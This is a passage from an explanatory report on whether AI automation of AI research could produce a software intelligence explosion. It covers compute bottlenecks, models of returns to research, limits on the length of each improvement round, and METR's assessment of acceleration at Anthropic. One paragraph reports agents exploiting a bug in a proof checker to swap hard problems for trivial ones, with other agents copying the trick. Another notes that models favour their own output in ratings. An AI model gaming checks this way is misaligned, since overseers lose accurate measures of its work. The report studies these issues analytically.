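The second version has a worse problem. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for research as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the real ratio had stayed the same, but neither estimate is reliable if it changed as the companies grew.

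The two results are therefore only weak evidence about σ, but they do narrow the dispute. Computing power per employee has grown enormously since 2014, and companies still want more, which would be surprising if raw computing power and labour were strong complements. It is still unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Experiments on experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more analysis of old records is unlikely to settle the value of σ. They estimate that leading companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on chips and a third on labour. If σ is 1, multiplying AI researchers increases only the labour third of research effort, so r has to be divided by three. That brings all their central estimates of r below 1, including those for language models (1.89) and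 computer vision (1.26).

This would rule out self-sustaining acceleration but not a burst of progress. With labour's share at a third, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold and makes progress about four times as fast at first. If r is 1.2 before the correction and efficiency had been doubling every four months, the first year would bring about two years of progress. Progress would slow to its old pace a little over two months after that.

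Ho and Whitfill propose several experiments. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and count the useful innovations each group finds. It could test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It could also vary algorithms and training data separately, to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Some of these experiments would need as much computing power as a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

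In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from AI companies, including results from trials that randomly vary the amounts of labour and computing power. As cheaper substitutes, they suggested using AI labour in the trials, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

A survey about doubling labour would be unlikely to give a clear estimate of σ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell these increases apart. A tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 respectively, so the survey or the trial would need changes of about that size. AI labour makes such a trial possible, since no company can hire ten times as many good researchers for a month.

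### Doing more with the same chips

People who expect an explosion doubt that a fixed supply of chips would keep the number of experiments fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and could keep doing so.

If an algorithm halves the computing power needed both to run an AI researcher and to run an experiment, the same chips can run twice as many of each. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, as it would without a bottleneck.

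This argument works if researchers can keep learning from tests that reach a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms reduce the computing power those tests need every year. But if a useful test has to keep up with the newest model, the argument fails, because a better algorithm benefits the test and the newest model equally, and each test still needs the same fraction of the company's chips.

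Small experiments would also ease the computing bottleneck. A team that can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size run. Researchers already rely on such predictions, so AI would have to improve them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement of this kind raises the pace once but leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

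AI might also choose its experiments better. In Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. This is the clearest case so far of reasoning taking the place of computing power. But the tasks had a score to aim for, and models are much weaker at deciding which research is worth doing.

Finally, AI could waste fewer experiments. Some experiments fail because of bugs, and others repeat what a colleague has already tried. If half of a company's experiments were wasted in these ways, eliminating the waste would double the number of useful ones. But that doubling could happen only once, and nobody outside the companies knows the real fraction.

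Choosing better experiments is the most promising of these, because it has no obvious limit near today's level. It also depends directly on how well AI reasons, so the bottleneck would ease as AI improved.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models, and the field's history is discouraging on this point. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year.

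The transformer is one of the scale-dependent changes. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), another is the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets could easily miss ideas like these. For example, an idea might save no computing power in a very small training run but improve efficiency by a further factor of two with each tenfold increase in size. It would make a run a million times larger 64 times as efficient, but someone who tested it only at the smallest size would see no benefit and discard it.

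A more careful researcher would test the idea at three sizes, each ten times the last. The idea would save nothing at the first size, but the savings would be twofold at the second and fourfold at the third. This trend would be obvious with a ten-thousandth of the computing power needed for a full-scale test. Small experiments can therefore reveal scale-dependent ideas, though less easily than other ideas, if the trend is regular and begins at a small enough size. They would still miss an idea that had no effect until above the sizes tested.

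Scale also matters because algorithms that help only in ever larger training runs would stop helping if the stock of chips were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues' evidence conclusively refutes the usual assumption that algorithms help equally at every scale.

In a December 2026 article, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Better algorithms have therefore improved models with smaller training runs than outsiders supposed, which counts against the idea that progress would soon stop if training runs stopped growing.

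But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if the gains came from better algorithms and the company needed many experiments to find them. With a fixed stock of chips, algorithms could then still improve a lot, but finding the improvements would take longer.

Kaplan's correction is also a problem for Whitfill and Wu, who took their training compute figures from public estimates. If those estimates were too high by a growing margin, labs could run more full-size experiments over time than Whitfill and Wu's second version implies.

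### Data and work that is hard to check

Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better data. Ho and Whitfill say that if this is true, they might think an explosion less likely. Patel compared public datasets and also found evidence that data was responsible, but drew the opposite conclusion because AI could do the work of improving data too.

Researchers disagree about where the next data will come from. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that developers could keep adding problems and feedback for reinforcement learning, with AI helping to design them. That should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, good feedback may have to come from people or real-world use. Davidson argues in the Forethought discussion that neither a shortage of data nor AI that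 excels only in the laboratory would stop an intelligence explosion.

Work that is hard to check could hold back research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running a finished model on fewer chips, and less with new network designs. If two processes use equal resources and AI reduces what only one of them needs, efficiency can at most double. After that, the pace depends on the people working on the other process.

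### Why the slower of two improvements decides

Most models of an explosion treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is wrong because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

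Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. AI's capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. People do the rest, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 between them in the main estimate.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an acceleration, because people become the bottleneck. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do is

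human labour ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)^(1/(1−σ))

The limit is about six times what the staff could do alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them.

Capability alone can't sustain an acceleration either. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more can do at most the research of 2,000 people, even if AI learns to do every task. To go further, it needs AI that does more work per chip.

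Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress accelerates without end only if both are above 1, and the lower of the two sets the speed.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli estimates that if AI research has a similar mix of task lengths to METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could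 do before. The result is a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

This is probably the more optimistic of the two estimates. It assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but GPT-6 Astra did badly on one of Epoch's tasks because it didn't detect that its results made no sense. Choosing a research question may take a person an afternoon and still be among the last tasks that AI learns. Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs, also give a lower median of 2.01.

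The efficiency return is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything below 2 would be too little. Tadepalli obtained this number by combining four estimates of yearly progress and dividing the result by the growth in research staff, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. Taken one at a time, the four estimates give very different answers:

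| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to pretrain language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

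The first estimate fits the model best, because the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them, not training them. But it is based on only a few AI models over a short period.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, which the paper counts as a software intelligence explosion. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but AI took over tasks too slowly, and in the remaining 7% both were too slow. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

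Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The figure is also a poor guide to how many years of progress would happen within months. With an efficiency return of 1.07 and a λ of 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would eventually take only about 3% less time than the one before. That counts as an explosion in the model, though the speed-up would be barely noticeable. A simulation in which efficiency falls just short of an explosion could still include a few years of very fast progress.

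### Putting experiments back

The only computing power Tadepalli's model includes is that used to run AI researchers. It leaves out training runs and experiments, so it can't be used to tell whether a shortage of chips for either would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli acknowledges this and calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If Ho and Whitfill's correction applied here, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36, and the 49% would fall substantially.

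Another omission could instead make the model underestimate progress. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model treats this only as a more efficient way of doing an existing task, but such an AI might need far fewer experiments for each discovery. The model also never reaches full automation, because people always do some share of the tasks.

A later post restores experiments to the calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

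software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company therefore has good reason to buy them more chips. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

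This weakens Davidson's argument that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. If Anthropic's research chips were multiplying at the same time, the speed-up is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, though local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If experiments strictly limited research, research effort would grow roughly as fast as the supply of chips for running them. That rate is close to the recent growth in research effort, so AI would keep improving quickly, but millions of artificial researchers would speed it up very little.

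## How short each round of improvement can get, and where growth stops

Each round of improvement takes time, even for a company with all the chips, data and ideas it needs, because someone has to design the new model, train it and check that it works before it can start on its own successor. Premise 5 of the claim is that these rounds are short and that AI can improve a great deal before it reaches a ceiling. Ord's mathematical analysis of the length of a round makes growth to infinity very unlikely, but it is still quite compatible with years' worth of progress in months.

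### Growth in steps

In AI research, the generation time, or the time for one trip around the feedback loop, can be months or years. It is much shorter in audio feedback. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to it. The howl builds up in steps of that length, which are so short that people hear a smooth rise.

Most mathematical models of an explosion, including those based on Jones's equation, treat AI as improving continuously rather than in steps, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. This assumption matters a lot when growth is fast. Suppose that in each round AI gains an amount equal to the square of its current level. Starting from 1, its level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five rounds. It grows extremely fast but is still finite after every round. If AI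 instead improved continuously at the same rate, its level would reach infinity by the end of the first round.

In the usual continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date, except in a narrow range of equations that Ord found. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can never reach infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. It can still be faster than exponential if the percentage gain keeps rising from one round to the next. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default, although earlier models made it look like a curiosity.

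### What it would take to reach infinity

Call the length of the first round T₁, the second T₂ and so on, and call the gains in ability from those rounds ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Ord names the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone can complete infinitely many steps. The rounds have to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first round lasts one month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two months. But if the rounds last one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit and the condition fails. The second requirement is much easier to meet, because a constant gain of one unit per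 round, continued forever, is enough.

If rounds of improvement shrink too slowly, an AI's level can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, and the AI multiplies its level A by 2^A in each round. If it starts at 1, its level after four rounds, or about two months, is a number with more than 600 digits, but it remains finite at every later date. In another example, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to the level. This level does reach infinity, after a little over eight years, but the first million rounds take more than a year and add only about 14 units.

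So whether growth ever becomes infinite is a poor guide to how much progress happens in the first few years. The everyday claim of a rapid intelligence explosion depends on that early progress, which depends on how long each round takes and how much it improves the AI.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Ord also retells an old argument by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning. In it, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, so speed reaches infinity after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

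The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more complicated because it includes money. Computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, and people keep buying artificial computer scientists, which speed up the doubling. If the first year's spending buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human computer science community, the equations reach infinity in about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, they reach it in about 21.5 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations would break down before then, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

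Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, about as long as a large training run takes today. The simpler version of the example then changes as follows:

| Doubling | Length without a floor | Total time | Length with a floor | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
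| 4th | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 46.5 months | 3 months | 48 months |
| 10th | about 34 hours | just under 48 months | 3 months | 63 months |

With the floor, growth speeds up for 45 months and then settles into a steady exponential of four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without the floor, it is 32 times its starting level. Doublings then come eight times as often as they did at the start, so each calendar year brings as much progress as eight years would have at the original pace. The floor prevents the singularity, but the everyday claim can still be true.

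The speed of the steady phase depends on both the length of each round and the gain from it. With four rounds a year, a 10% gain per round compounds to 46% a year, while a tenfold gain compounds to 10,000-fold. Ord therefore warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. If each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round still takes three months.

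### Which loops are short

Solomonoff's loop depends on improving computer hardware, which is one of the slowest things to improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish explosions by how much of the process AI has taken over. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it manufactures them as well, which requires factories and the machines inside them. Software can improve fastest, but an explosion that includes hardware can grow further before it reaches its limits.

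The rounds differ enormously in length:

| What AI improves | Rough length of a round today | What limits the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and the software around a model | Seconds to days | The model itself stays the same |
| The model, through a new training run | Months | Training takes time even with many researchers |
| Chip designs | A year or more | Engineers have to make and test the chips |
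| Chip factories and their machines | Years to decades | Construction and new manufacturing methods |

The loop in the first row takes seconds and could run millions of times a year, but Ord expects the gains from such loops to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Suppose an agent needs one day to make a fixed model 50% more useful by rewriting its tools. Each new model then gets its 50% almost at once and improves no further until the next one arrives. If the tools have to be rewritten for every model, the short loop makes AI better at every date, but the training runs still determine the long-run growth rate, except to the extent that the extra 50% helps researchers prepare the next run.

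Some short loops may accumulate more than that. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems produce proofs, software tools and notes that other copies can use without retraining. They compare this to human culture, which made people far more capable while their brains hardly changed. An AI's successors can also learn from the same material during training. If most of the useful progress came without retraining, a round of improvement could take less than three months. Nobody has measured how far an unchanged model could get.

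The number of researchers can change quickly too. Genewein and colleagues note that a company could run roughly 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, whereas the eighteenfold rise in chip research took decades. Adding researchers shortens the time each round spends on thinking, but does much less to shorten training and experiments, which use the same chips.

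### Training each model from scratch

Training time probably sets the most important limit on how short each round of improvement can get in a software explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, examined how much this limit matters. When a training method becomes twice as efficient, developers normally use it to train a better model with the same computing power. They could instead train a model as good as the previous one with half the computing power, which would take half the time.

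Forethought's central estimate is that, after full automation, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If developers also want training runs to be half as long by then, they need one more doubling of efficiency. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay in more explosive scenarios. For example, if one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have been enough, developers would need two.

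This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled what would happen if full automation arrived suddenly, with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025 but the latest training run having taken 100 days. The table gives the number of months until the model's equations reach infinity:

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
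|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The lower rows also start at a faster pace, so the number of doublings doesn't account for all of the difference between them. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins, but that finishing this quickly is much more plausible if they take a month or less.

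Part of the delay arises because the versions with retraining spend half their computing power on training and half on research, while the version without retraining spends all of it on research. However, the model also assumes that training can keep becoming more efficient forever, which is why growth can reach infinity at all. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some point, and growth would then become exponential before any of the dates in the table. The dates are best read as showing how much a slow start delays growth.

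### How many years might fit into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. These estimates assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that all the gains come from software.

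Davidson and Houlden's simulations depend mainly on three quantities: how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of automation, the returns to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, when better software and more computing power contributed about equally. Software alone therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. If r is 1, the pace stays constant after the initial jump, so that jump has to be at least sixfold.

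Three years of progress corresponds to about a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, which is enough for r to speed up or slow down progress considerably. Fitting those doublings into one year means one about every five weeks. Each round would have to make AI about 5.6 times as efficient if rounds take three months, or about 1.8 times if they take one month. Ten years of progress in one year would require a 316-fold gain from each three-month round, or nearly sevenfold from each monthly one. Three years of progress in one seems possible with today's training times if the gains per round are large. Ten years in one almost certainly requires much shorter rounds, or large improvements that don't need a new training run.

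The distance to the limit is the least certain of the three quantities. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by asking various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then having others review the results. In a reply to a reader, one of them accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also make a small explosion more likely, because the limit might be close to where AI is when the explosion starts.

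### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably pass through several phases. At first, people do all the research, and AI improves at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth faster than exponential. Once rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches a ceiling.

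In the example with the three-month floor, the climb takes 45 months. If the ceiling were about a thousand times the starting level, AI could keep doubling every three months, its fastest pace, for only another year and a half.

There might be little warning of the end. In the standard equation for growth that levels off,

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K)

where k is the growth rate far below the ceiling and K is the height of the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, AI still grows at 90% of its full rate. At half the ceiling the rate has fallen by half, and by then only one more doubling remains.

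Writers on the subject sometimes assume that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough position, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. He also lists several lower places where an explosion could stop:

- Energy and materials are finite. The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
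- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may likewise be far worse than the best possible algorithm.
- Training data lacks a lot of information, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it from getting even that far.

An explosion could therefore end well short of superintelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels. The everyday claim only requires the ceiling to be a few years of progress away. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year: 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from more investment and threefold from better algorithms. If algorithms could close the 100,000-fold gap that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate between language models and the brain, that alone would allow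 about five years of progress at the recent pace.

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement. They expect growth from recursive self-improvement to follow an S-shaped curve eventually, but say nobody knows when it would start to flatten. Two of the obstacles they describe directly affect how long each round of improvement takes and where growth stops.

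Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, calls the first the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If this is a real barrier, AI would have to form new concepts from observation and test them against the physical world, so each round would take as long as the experiments do. That would slow physics or biology much more than AI research, where most experiments run on computers. The barrier could still matter for AI research if the next big advance needs a concept that nobody has thought of. Even then, Genewein and colleagues expect that large groups of human-level systems could achieve far more than any single system.

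Evaluation is the more immediate obstacle. Each round has to end with a test of whether the new AI is better, and existing tests are often too easy or flawed. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Several agents protested and organised a boycott, but they couldn't stop the cheating. A company that ran very fast rounds using a score like this would see the score rise quickly while its AI got no better at research. Careful evaluation would avoid this but lengthen each round, and evaluation gets harder once AI is better than the people who write the tests.

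### When infinity means little

The same growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, and Ord thinks researchers rarely have good grounds for calling one scale the natural one. The choice of scale can therefore change whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential, but it usually doesn't change whether progress reaches infinity, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

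This no longer holds if one of the measures has a maximum. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one task out of 10, then one out of 100, then one out of 1,000. The number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the AI became so reliable at those tasks that it stopped making mistakes, the number of tasks per mistake would be infinite and the success rate would be 100%, without anything impossible having happened.

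Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per mistake. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in METR's test perfectly, whatever their length. Those tasks are mostly routine professional work on a computer, and the longest take people 16 hours. Such an AI could still be worse than people at learning from experience or having original ideas. Another AI could be far better than it at harder tasks, or do METR's tasks with much less computing power.

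Ord also shows that no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because progress can always speed up or slow down later. Returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are some evidence against it, but near 1 a small error in the data can reverse the forecast. The everyday claim of an explosion is easier to test, since it concerns progress over only a few years. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These times are measured in days or months, so they don't depend on how intelligence is defined.

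## What has been measured inside AI companies

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Most of the evidence isn't public, and the part that is also fits other explanations.

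### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but the company gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR studied the scores of unreleased models but did not try out the models.

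METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said that a pace 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have been surprising.

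The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let the analysis include models the company never released.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
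| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than AECI indicates, which would make 1.9 too high, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

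The index alone is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but the speed-up could be anywhere from barely noticeable to almost threefold. METR's figure of about twofold also relies on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

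In the interviews, one researcher said that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so people left some experiments undone, but that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. In October 2026, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

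METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But Anthropic could also have sped up by giving researchers more chips for experiments, so Tadepalli estimates that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered but could not reveal the redacted content. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

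Those are very nearly the quantities needed to test premises 3 and 4 of the claim. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of METR's central conclusions is that nobody observed a bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is believable, and it means companies have the most reason to hide the most useful evidence about an intelligence explosion.

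METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. But METR is not completely independent. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

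A second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers what Anthropic told the public in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

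According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter scientifically, but that difference can decide whether a company says it has crossed its own threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

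### The companies' own figures

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Those ratings may be too high, since models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of work Claude does would be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps people with the other 74%, which would raise that figure, but checking its work takes time, which would lower it.

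Engineers' output of code has risen much more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In the simplest economic model, an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by eight to the power of coding's share of research, so output more than doubles if that share is above a third. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

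Tom's Hardware reports two more of Anthropic's figures. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test where models try to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

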